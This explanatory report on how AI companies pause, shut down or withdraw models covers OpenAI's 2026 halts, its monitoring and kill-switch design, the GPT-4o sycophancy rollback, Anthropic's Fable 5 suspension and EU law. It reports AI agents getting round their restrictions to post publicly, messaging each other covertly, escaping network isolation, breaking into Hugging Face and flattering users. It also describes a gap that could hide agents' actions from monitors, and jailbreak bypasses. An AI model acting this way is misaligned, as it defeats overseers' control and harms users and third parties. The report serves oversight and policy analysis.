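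At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The explicit halt ends once OpenAI has specified them, even if it has not yet put them in place. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

Version 2 sets out detailed safeguards only for High models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the response to Critical models was still missing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

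The framework contains much less about models that already have customers. OpenAI must reassess a released model if it significantly changes the model or how people can use it. If it finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, it will check that evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards", but the framework does not specify what happens if the review finds them insufficient. OpenAI also treats its capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it accepts that a released model may turn out to be more dangerous than it seemed. If Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, proved to be Critical six months after launch, the framework would require its maker to stop developing it further but would not explicitly require the maker to cut off its customers.

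### A long-running model

The first halt involved the internal model that in May disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. The model could work alone for very long periods, and some OpenAI staff had limited, monitored access to it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack. After an hour of trying, it got round its restrictions and posted the results publicly on GitHub.

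OpenAI paused internal use of this model and built the new safeguards described earlier. It tested them by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, though the missed behaviour included a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. The company then restored limited access. It did not say how long the pause lasted, but the pause had ended several weeks before the company described it on 20 July.

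### The Hugging Face attack

In May, agents in training for a different research model began leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. About a month later, on-call staff decided they did not need to stop an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

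In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew of, repaired the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, the day the company finished the repair. The interruption achieved little because OpenAI restarted the evaluations before it understood the problem.

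Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to hacking tasks they could not solve. In an independent investigation, METR and Redwood Research (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, after a security alert, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

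It then halted several things at once:

- **Research runs.** OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research systems wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, but some runs stayed paused for weeks.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems.
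- **The largest planned training run.** OpenAI held this back until 28 August, more than five weeks after it had discovered the attack. It restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI treated the research model that led the attack more strictly. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a shutdown rather than a pause, and the company announced no condition for bringing the model back. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

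### Astra

The Astra pause began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical and its largest run was still on hold. The pause covered only internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some training and evaluation already met them and continued, but a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

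On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol without its production safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

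The Astra pause had no single end date, because each workload could resume when it met the new requirements. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September.

### The September failure

On 20 September, an agent in training that was not allowed to use the live internet for a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring caught this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

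OpenAI first stopped only that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. A staff member described a wider halt, writing that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Inference means running a model to produce output, with or without tools. Both descriptions seem to refer to internal work.

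OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts from the incident itself. OpenAI decided on the wider pause sometime between the incident and 25 September, when it published its account, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

The restart condition was better than the one in early July. OpenAI had promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the whole system further before resuming. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems and closed the several new ways out that they found. It restarted training without live internet access and did not resume training the model involved in the incident.

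OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met the condition. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

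### How OpenAI stops a run

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. Staff then have the further 30 minutes described earlier to clear the most serious alerts. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection, even if everyone followed the procedure.

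Before July, OpenAI monitored most internal coding work and many of its main training runs, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring takes roughly 20 units of computing for every 100 that the monitored models use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

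OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack to see whether its new monitoring system would have caught it. In the replay, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation of the same attack to improve the system. The September incident was a fairer test because it was new, and although detection worked well then, the stop did not.

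If the alert belonged to the most serious class, as a breach of network isolation surely should, staff had 30 minutes to end that run and took five times as long. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have thought the run was allowed to continue because it was still going. An unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none if people wait for it to act.

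OpenAI responded by building the Control Room, a central system for cutting off research runs. Each run has an identification number, and the software that operates the model checks with the Control Room whether that run may continue. If a researcher or an automated monitor has ordered a stop, the software refuses to produce more output, so OpenAI does not depend on a faulty run to shut itself down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program may keep running but can no longer use the model.

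Stopping a model can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking it for every request. If the Control Room fails or is attacked, requests to the models are blocked until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This default is sensible because a capable agent could otherwise escape control by disabling the Control Room.

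The 35 seconds start only when the order is given. If staff had used the Control Room in September but taken just as long to decide, the run would still have lasted about two and a half hours. The option of having a monitor give the order automatically therefore matters more than the speed of the switch. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often the company has used it.

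### Which halts did the framework require?

| Halt | Closest rule in version 2 | Did the rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model | No, because use was limited |
| Research runs after the Hugging Face attack | Adequate security for High models in development | Not explicitly |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning | The same | Not explicitly |
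| Largest training run | Extra safeguards for models forecast to become Critical | Probably, from 7 August |
| Astra work below the new security bar | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Yes, and perhaps a wider halt |
| September pause | Sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is in development | Probably, by implication |

Astra is the hardest case for OpenAI. When the company told Axios about its findings, it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", in Axios' words (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework requires a halt, and OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue.

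OpenAI has two plausible defences. The first is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical. This defence is rather weak, because OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold in this situation. The rule on extra safeguards during development also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

The second defence is better, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter security controls on the same day as its finding. Work that met those controls could arguably continue. However, the framework requires a Critical standard for safeguards as well as security, and OpenAI had published none. On 18 August it was still describing requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks. It may have settled the standard internally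 before letting the work continue, but outsiders cannot tell. On a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped until that standard existed.

A complete halt would also have stopped the training that made Astra more likely to respect security restrictions, because that training counted as development. A better rule might exempt safety work done in secure conditions. OpenAI could have written such an exemption into the framework before it needed one, as it had expected to do.

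The July halts are easier to judge. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and did not designate any model Critical until Astra, so by its own ratings no Critical model took part in the attack. Whether the research model was Critical is debatable. Its agents used several unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems with no human directing them, which resembles the second definition of Critical, though Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. The rating made little practical difference, since OpenAI shut the model down anyway.

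Version 2 does not specify a halt when the security that High models need during development fails. One could still reasonably argue that the attack showed such a failure, and that a company without the required security should stop. OpenAI chose to stop much more than the text clearly required, despite considerable cost and delay, but it could also have chosen to stop much less.

In September, OpenAI explained its decision by pointing to the run's safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption proved false, so the argument for continuing no longer held. Such safety cases are a newer internal requirement and are not part of version 2. They may be better halting conditions than capability thresholds because each one identifies in advance the facts that a particular run depends on.

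### Did the public keep using GPT-5.6 Sol?

All six halts concerned training or internal use, and no customer appears to have lost access to a model because of them. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a small part in the Hugging Face attack. Its agents reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect the functionality or availability of its products, so Sol almost certainly stayed in service. OpenAI made this choice itself, but a bill in Congress would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after such an incident, according to The Next Web (2026).

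There was a reasonable case for keeping Sol available. During the attack the models ran with reduced safeguards, while the public version had filters, monitoring and instructions that discouraged such behaviour. When OpenAI tested models on similar tasks after the attack, it found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make attacks on the surrounding systems more than 100 times less likely. If that reduction applied to Sol's 56% rate in the temptation tests, Sol would attempt an attack in fewer than 1 in 170 tests. That rate is not negligible for a model with many users, even if few of them set it tasks this hard. OpenAI also did not have these results when it first left Sol in service.

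The framework did not require OpenAI to withdraw Sol. At most it required a review of Sol's safeguards, and even that is uncertain, because the production safeguards had not been running and so had not failed. The later tests were much like a review. If they had gone badly, OpenAI would have had no published rule for what to do about existing users.

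## How is a deployed model withdrawn, and when has it happened?

OpenAI's halts in 2026 mainly affected its own researchers. Withdrawing a model from customers is harder, because they may have built products on it and other companies may be selling access to it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o from ChatGPT users in April 2025, and Anthropic cut off everyone using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Neither company appears to have acted because of its safety framework.

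### From blocking one account to a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the steps a developer can take into five groups. The table applies them to Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier.

| Measure | Example | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block accounts that seek help with hacking, or admit only approved customers | Reliable knowledge of who its users are |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests an hour | A count of each customer's use |
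| Limits on functions | Filter outputs, or stop customers from training their own versions | Separate controls for each function |
| Limits on purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, or disconnect outside tools | Checks on what customers do with the model |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market | A fallback for customers, and cooperation from every company that hosts the model |

Limits on users and purposes depend on how well the company knows its customers. It can usually identify people who pay it directly, but it may know very little about someone who uses Kestrel through another firm's app.

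A company can take Kestrel off the market, destroy it, cut the power to the machines that run it, or refuse to redeploy it until independent reviewers approve. If staff cannot tell whether the previous version has the same fault, they may have to withdraw that version too.

O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to use mild measures readily and to keep shutdown for serious cases. In one of their hypothetical examples, mild measures fail because attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

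### Preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery

The study divides the work into four stages, adapted from cybersecurity. During the preparation stage, the company decides which dangers would justify which measures, names the people who may order them and trains its staff. It also arranges a fallback, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human workers. The fallback has to suit what customers use the model for. If Kestrel can read a 500-page contract and its predecessor can read only 100 pages, a legal service built on Kestrel will fail on long contracts after the switch, even though the predecessor is working normally.

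A company that has guaranteed its customers a minimum level of service could be under pressure to restore a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts include an exception for emergencies. They also want the company to agree refund terms in advance and to require customers in critical fields, such as emergency services, to keep a backup. Some customers will not keep one, and a contract that protects the developer from a lawsuit does not help a hospital whose software has stopped working.

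Many customers get models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which resells access and may hold a copy of the weights. The developer cannot always cut these customers off by itself, so it needs an agreement that requires the reseller to withdraw the model, preferably within a stated time.

During monitoring, staff collect test results, automated alerts, user complaints and news reports, and separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests. Then, during execution, they try to contain the harm and fix its cause. If someone is using Kestrel to design a pathogen, blocking the account may contain the harm and retraining the model may fix the cause, but neither helps if the person has already circulated the design.

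Some failures happen too fast for a person to contain. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. In a hypothetical example, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests in the middle of the night. This exceeds a preset limit of 3%, which automatically suspends the service for all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. staff have found signs of hacking, and the head of the security team shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive.

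The company also has to tell its customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first and helping them switch, while an email and a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers. In the recovery stage, the company tests its repair, ideally with outside experts, before it restores the model. The model should stay off if no repair is good enough.

### What happens to the weights?

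A company can withdraw a model without deleting its weights by refusing customers' requests. If it keeps the weights, it can study the fault, test a repair and restore the service quickly. But someone can still steal them, which is why Anthropic's old policy required it to delete weights it could not secure.

This method fails for open weights, because people who have downloaded them run their own copies and the developer can't refuse their requests or block their accounts. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that published weights have escaped American export licensing because nobody can practically contain their distribution. The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy of a private model either.

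Cloud companies could provide a partial remedy by refusing to host a dangerous open model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI runs on big computing clusters, many of which these companies own. A refusal would therefore make the model hard to offer to millions of people, but it would do little about a criminal who needs only one copy and a few machines.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

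OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

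When training the update with reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several expert testers told OpenAI before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them named sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. OpenAI relied on those results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

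The trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured success partly by users' ratings. Those ratings had helped to cause the problem, and a model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to be rated well.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it did not change the model itself, and it reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and Altman said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

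In response, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but they all concern launches and communication, and OpenAI did not say when or how quickly it would roll back another update.

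### Did the Preparedness Framework play any part?

The Preparedness Framework does not seem to have influenced the rollback. In its account of the episode, OpenAI mentions the framework only when discussing tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Version 2, published on 15 April, nine days before the release began, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, and sycophancy is not one of them. To add another, OpenAI would need a plausible route to harm that meets its definition of severe, and the harm would also have to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

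The new version had also dropped persuasion, the earlier category closest to sycophancy. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that guidance into a test that could stop a release.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 of the framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which is broadly how OpenAI made the GPT-4o update. But the framework's tests would have measured skills such as hacking, so they would probably have missed the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares the release with OpenAI's wider promises of "rigorous measurement" and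 suggests that the release was premature. OpenAI's account supports that criticism, though it does not show a breach of the framework.

The rollback shows that OpenAI could replace a very widely used model in about a day. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, since users were complaining and the old version was ready. Withdrawing a dangerous model that customers loved would be harder, because the company would have a commercial reason to keep it.

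### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

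Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government acted the next day.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5 |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
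| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The report of the 90-minute demand comes from a source at Anthropic. The times of the two notices come from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which both copy the companies' status pages.

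Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before making either model available outside the United States or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted by News Times (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the directive did not order the company to cut off all users. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

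The government's order restricted access only for certain users, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once. Reddie suggests that a complete suspension may also have served a political purpose, but Anthropic's practical explanation is convincing, because few online services know their users' citizenship and a mistake could have been a crime.

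Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which many customers could use instead. Anthropic reported errors on Opus 4.8 about 70 minutes after the suspension notice, according to a log kept by IsDown (2026). The log doesn't list a cause, and Anthropic's models also had errors on each of the two previous days, so the timing may be a coincidence. Still, a fallback model needs enough spare computing power to serve everyone who switches to it at once.

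Customers got almost no notice. Hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, according to Al Carns, a British member of parliament quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American customer with employees in Canada sued the government to overturn the directive.

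### How dangerous was the bypass?

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Reuters reported. He did not describe the bypass. White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by Nolan, later said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the administration reluctantly imposed controls after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

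Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the suspension, the company said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few simple software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models.

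By 30 June, after examining the evidence more fully, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

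If weaker models give the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little harm of that kind, so L in the earlier formula would be close to zero. But Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using an exceptionally capable hacking model, and officials could reasonably have worried that someone who had bypassed them once might get further next time.

Anthropic answered that it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so a small breach would expose only material in this safety margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. This is a good argument as long as breaches stay small, and the company relied on monitoring to catch larger ones.

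The government has published little that outsiders could use to judge its side. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of this bypass more strongly than the government's, although some of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of revenue at stake.

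The two sides also had no shared standard for how serious a bypass must be before a company withdraws a model. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

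For the worst cases, such as attackers already using a jailbreak to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start introducing "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model even then.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Limiting access to this list was the approved-customer measure that O'Brien and colleagues describe. The sequence makes sense because the government could approve a short list of known organisations much more easily than it could check the public.

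The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, a little over 18 days after users lost it. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the service slightly worse for many users, although Anthropic considered the technique largely harmless.

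In his first letter, Lutnick had not explained what Anthropic must do to get the controls lifted, beyond applying for licences. When he lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the later letter for Reuters, reported that the department kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The restart therefore depended on Anthropic's future conduct as well as on repairing the fault.

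### Comparing the two withdrawals

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Flattery that became clear in public use | A government order, after a report of a bypass |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The Commerce Department for foreign nationals, Anthropic for everyone else |
| Speed | About two days to notice, then about 24 hours for the rollback | Under five hours from the order to the cut-off |
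| Scope | One update, replaced by the previous version | Two models, for all users worldwide |
| Restart condition | None published | None at first except a licence, later a new safeguard and promises to the government |
| Role of the company's framework | None apparent | None apparent |

Anthropic's cut-off was much faster than OpenAI's rollback, partly because refusing requests is simpler than moving everyone to another version. At the earlier rate of 10 successful misuses an hour, a 24-hour rollback would allow 240 misuses and a five-hour cut-off would allow 50. Neither time is a good measure of how fast the company could act in an emergency, because OpenAI had already reduced the harm by changing the system prompt and Anthropic spent part of its time arguing with officials. Measured from the government's first call about the 90-minute deadline, Anthropic's cut-off took about nine hours.

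Both companies also acted within days of release, before many customers could have come to depend on what they lost. Earlier withdrawals were similarly quick. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days for making things up. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. Kestrel's developer would face far more pressure to keep it available after six months of customer use than Fable 5's developer did after three days.

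No company appears to have withdrawn a released model because its own safety framework required it. Anthropic's two statements on the suspension do not mention its Responsible Scaling Policy. The withdrawal clause that Anthropic dropped in February would probably not have applied either, because it depended on safeguards for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and Amazon's report concerned hacking. Anthropic considered and rejected withdrawal before the order arrived, but it had no published rule from which its customers or the government could have learned what kind of bypass would have changed its decision.

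## What do laws require companies to be able to stop?

No AI safety law in California, New York or the EU explicitly requires a company to be able to shut a model down. Such laws could also specify when a company must halt a model, make companies write their own conditions for halting, only hold companies to whatever conditions they have written, or let officials order a stop. Existing laws do some of these things. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an export-control order, not because an AI safety law required it.

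### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as biological attacks or loss of control. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and mitigate the risks, but does not mention withdrawing a model. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code, whose safety chapter goes further than the article. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

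Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories "will only proceed" with a model's development, sale or use if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must deal with them before proceeding. In particular, it will:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
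2. add safeguards or security
3. assess the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable.

Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawing an AI system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it includes disabling it for customers who already have it. Safety frameworks usually call this kind of recall "withdrawal" or "de-deployment".

Suppose Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, has been on sale in Europe for six months when its maker learns of a jailbreak that gets it to help with biological weapons. Before launch, the company had to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If one was that people could reliably get round the safeguards, the jailbreak has met it. The company must then repeat its full risk assessment, with a safety margin that allows for people defeating its safeguards. If the result is unacceptable,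 Measure 4.2 applies.

This is a halting condition, and in some ways a better one than Anthropic's old rule. It covers every systemic risk instead of one safeguard level, and it requires action when a risk is about to become unacceptable. Before restarting, the company must make a new decision that the risk is acceptable.

But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and, for the main risks, define them in measurable terms, but it could still choose lenient ones. It also decides whether a recall is "necessary" or a restriction is enough. The Code does not specify whether Kestrel must go offline during the new assessment. It only requires the company to update its report on the model "within a reasonable amount of time". Incident reports, by contrast, have fixed deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious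 cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused. The signatories have therefore committed to restrict or recall dangerous models, a commitment mostly missing from their own frameworks. xAI's framework, for instance, reuses the sentence about proceeding but omits withdrawal and recall. Anthropic deleted its own withdrawal rule in February 2026 but is still committed to the chapter's, at least for models it offers in Europe.

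### Can the European Commission order a withdrawal?

Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the AI Act. *Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, 3% would be €1.2 billion.

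Under Article 93, the Commission can request extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, even though those measures are more drastic. The Commission would presumably still want strong evidence, since it must show that a recall is necessary and appropriate, but the text does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

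The Commission is likely to take several steps before ordering a recall. It can first demand information. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself and obtain access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It may then hold talks with the company, and can make any safeguards the company offers legally binding. This process allows a careful decision but would be far too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using.

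These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. On 11 September, after the OpenAI incidents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

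The Commission does not appear to have used that power by early December. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator that learns of some incidents this way would struggle to order a timely halt.

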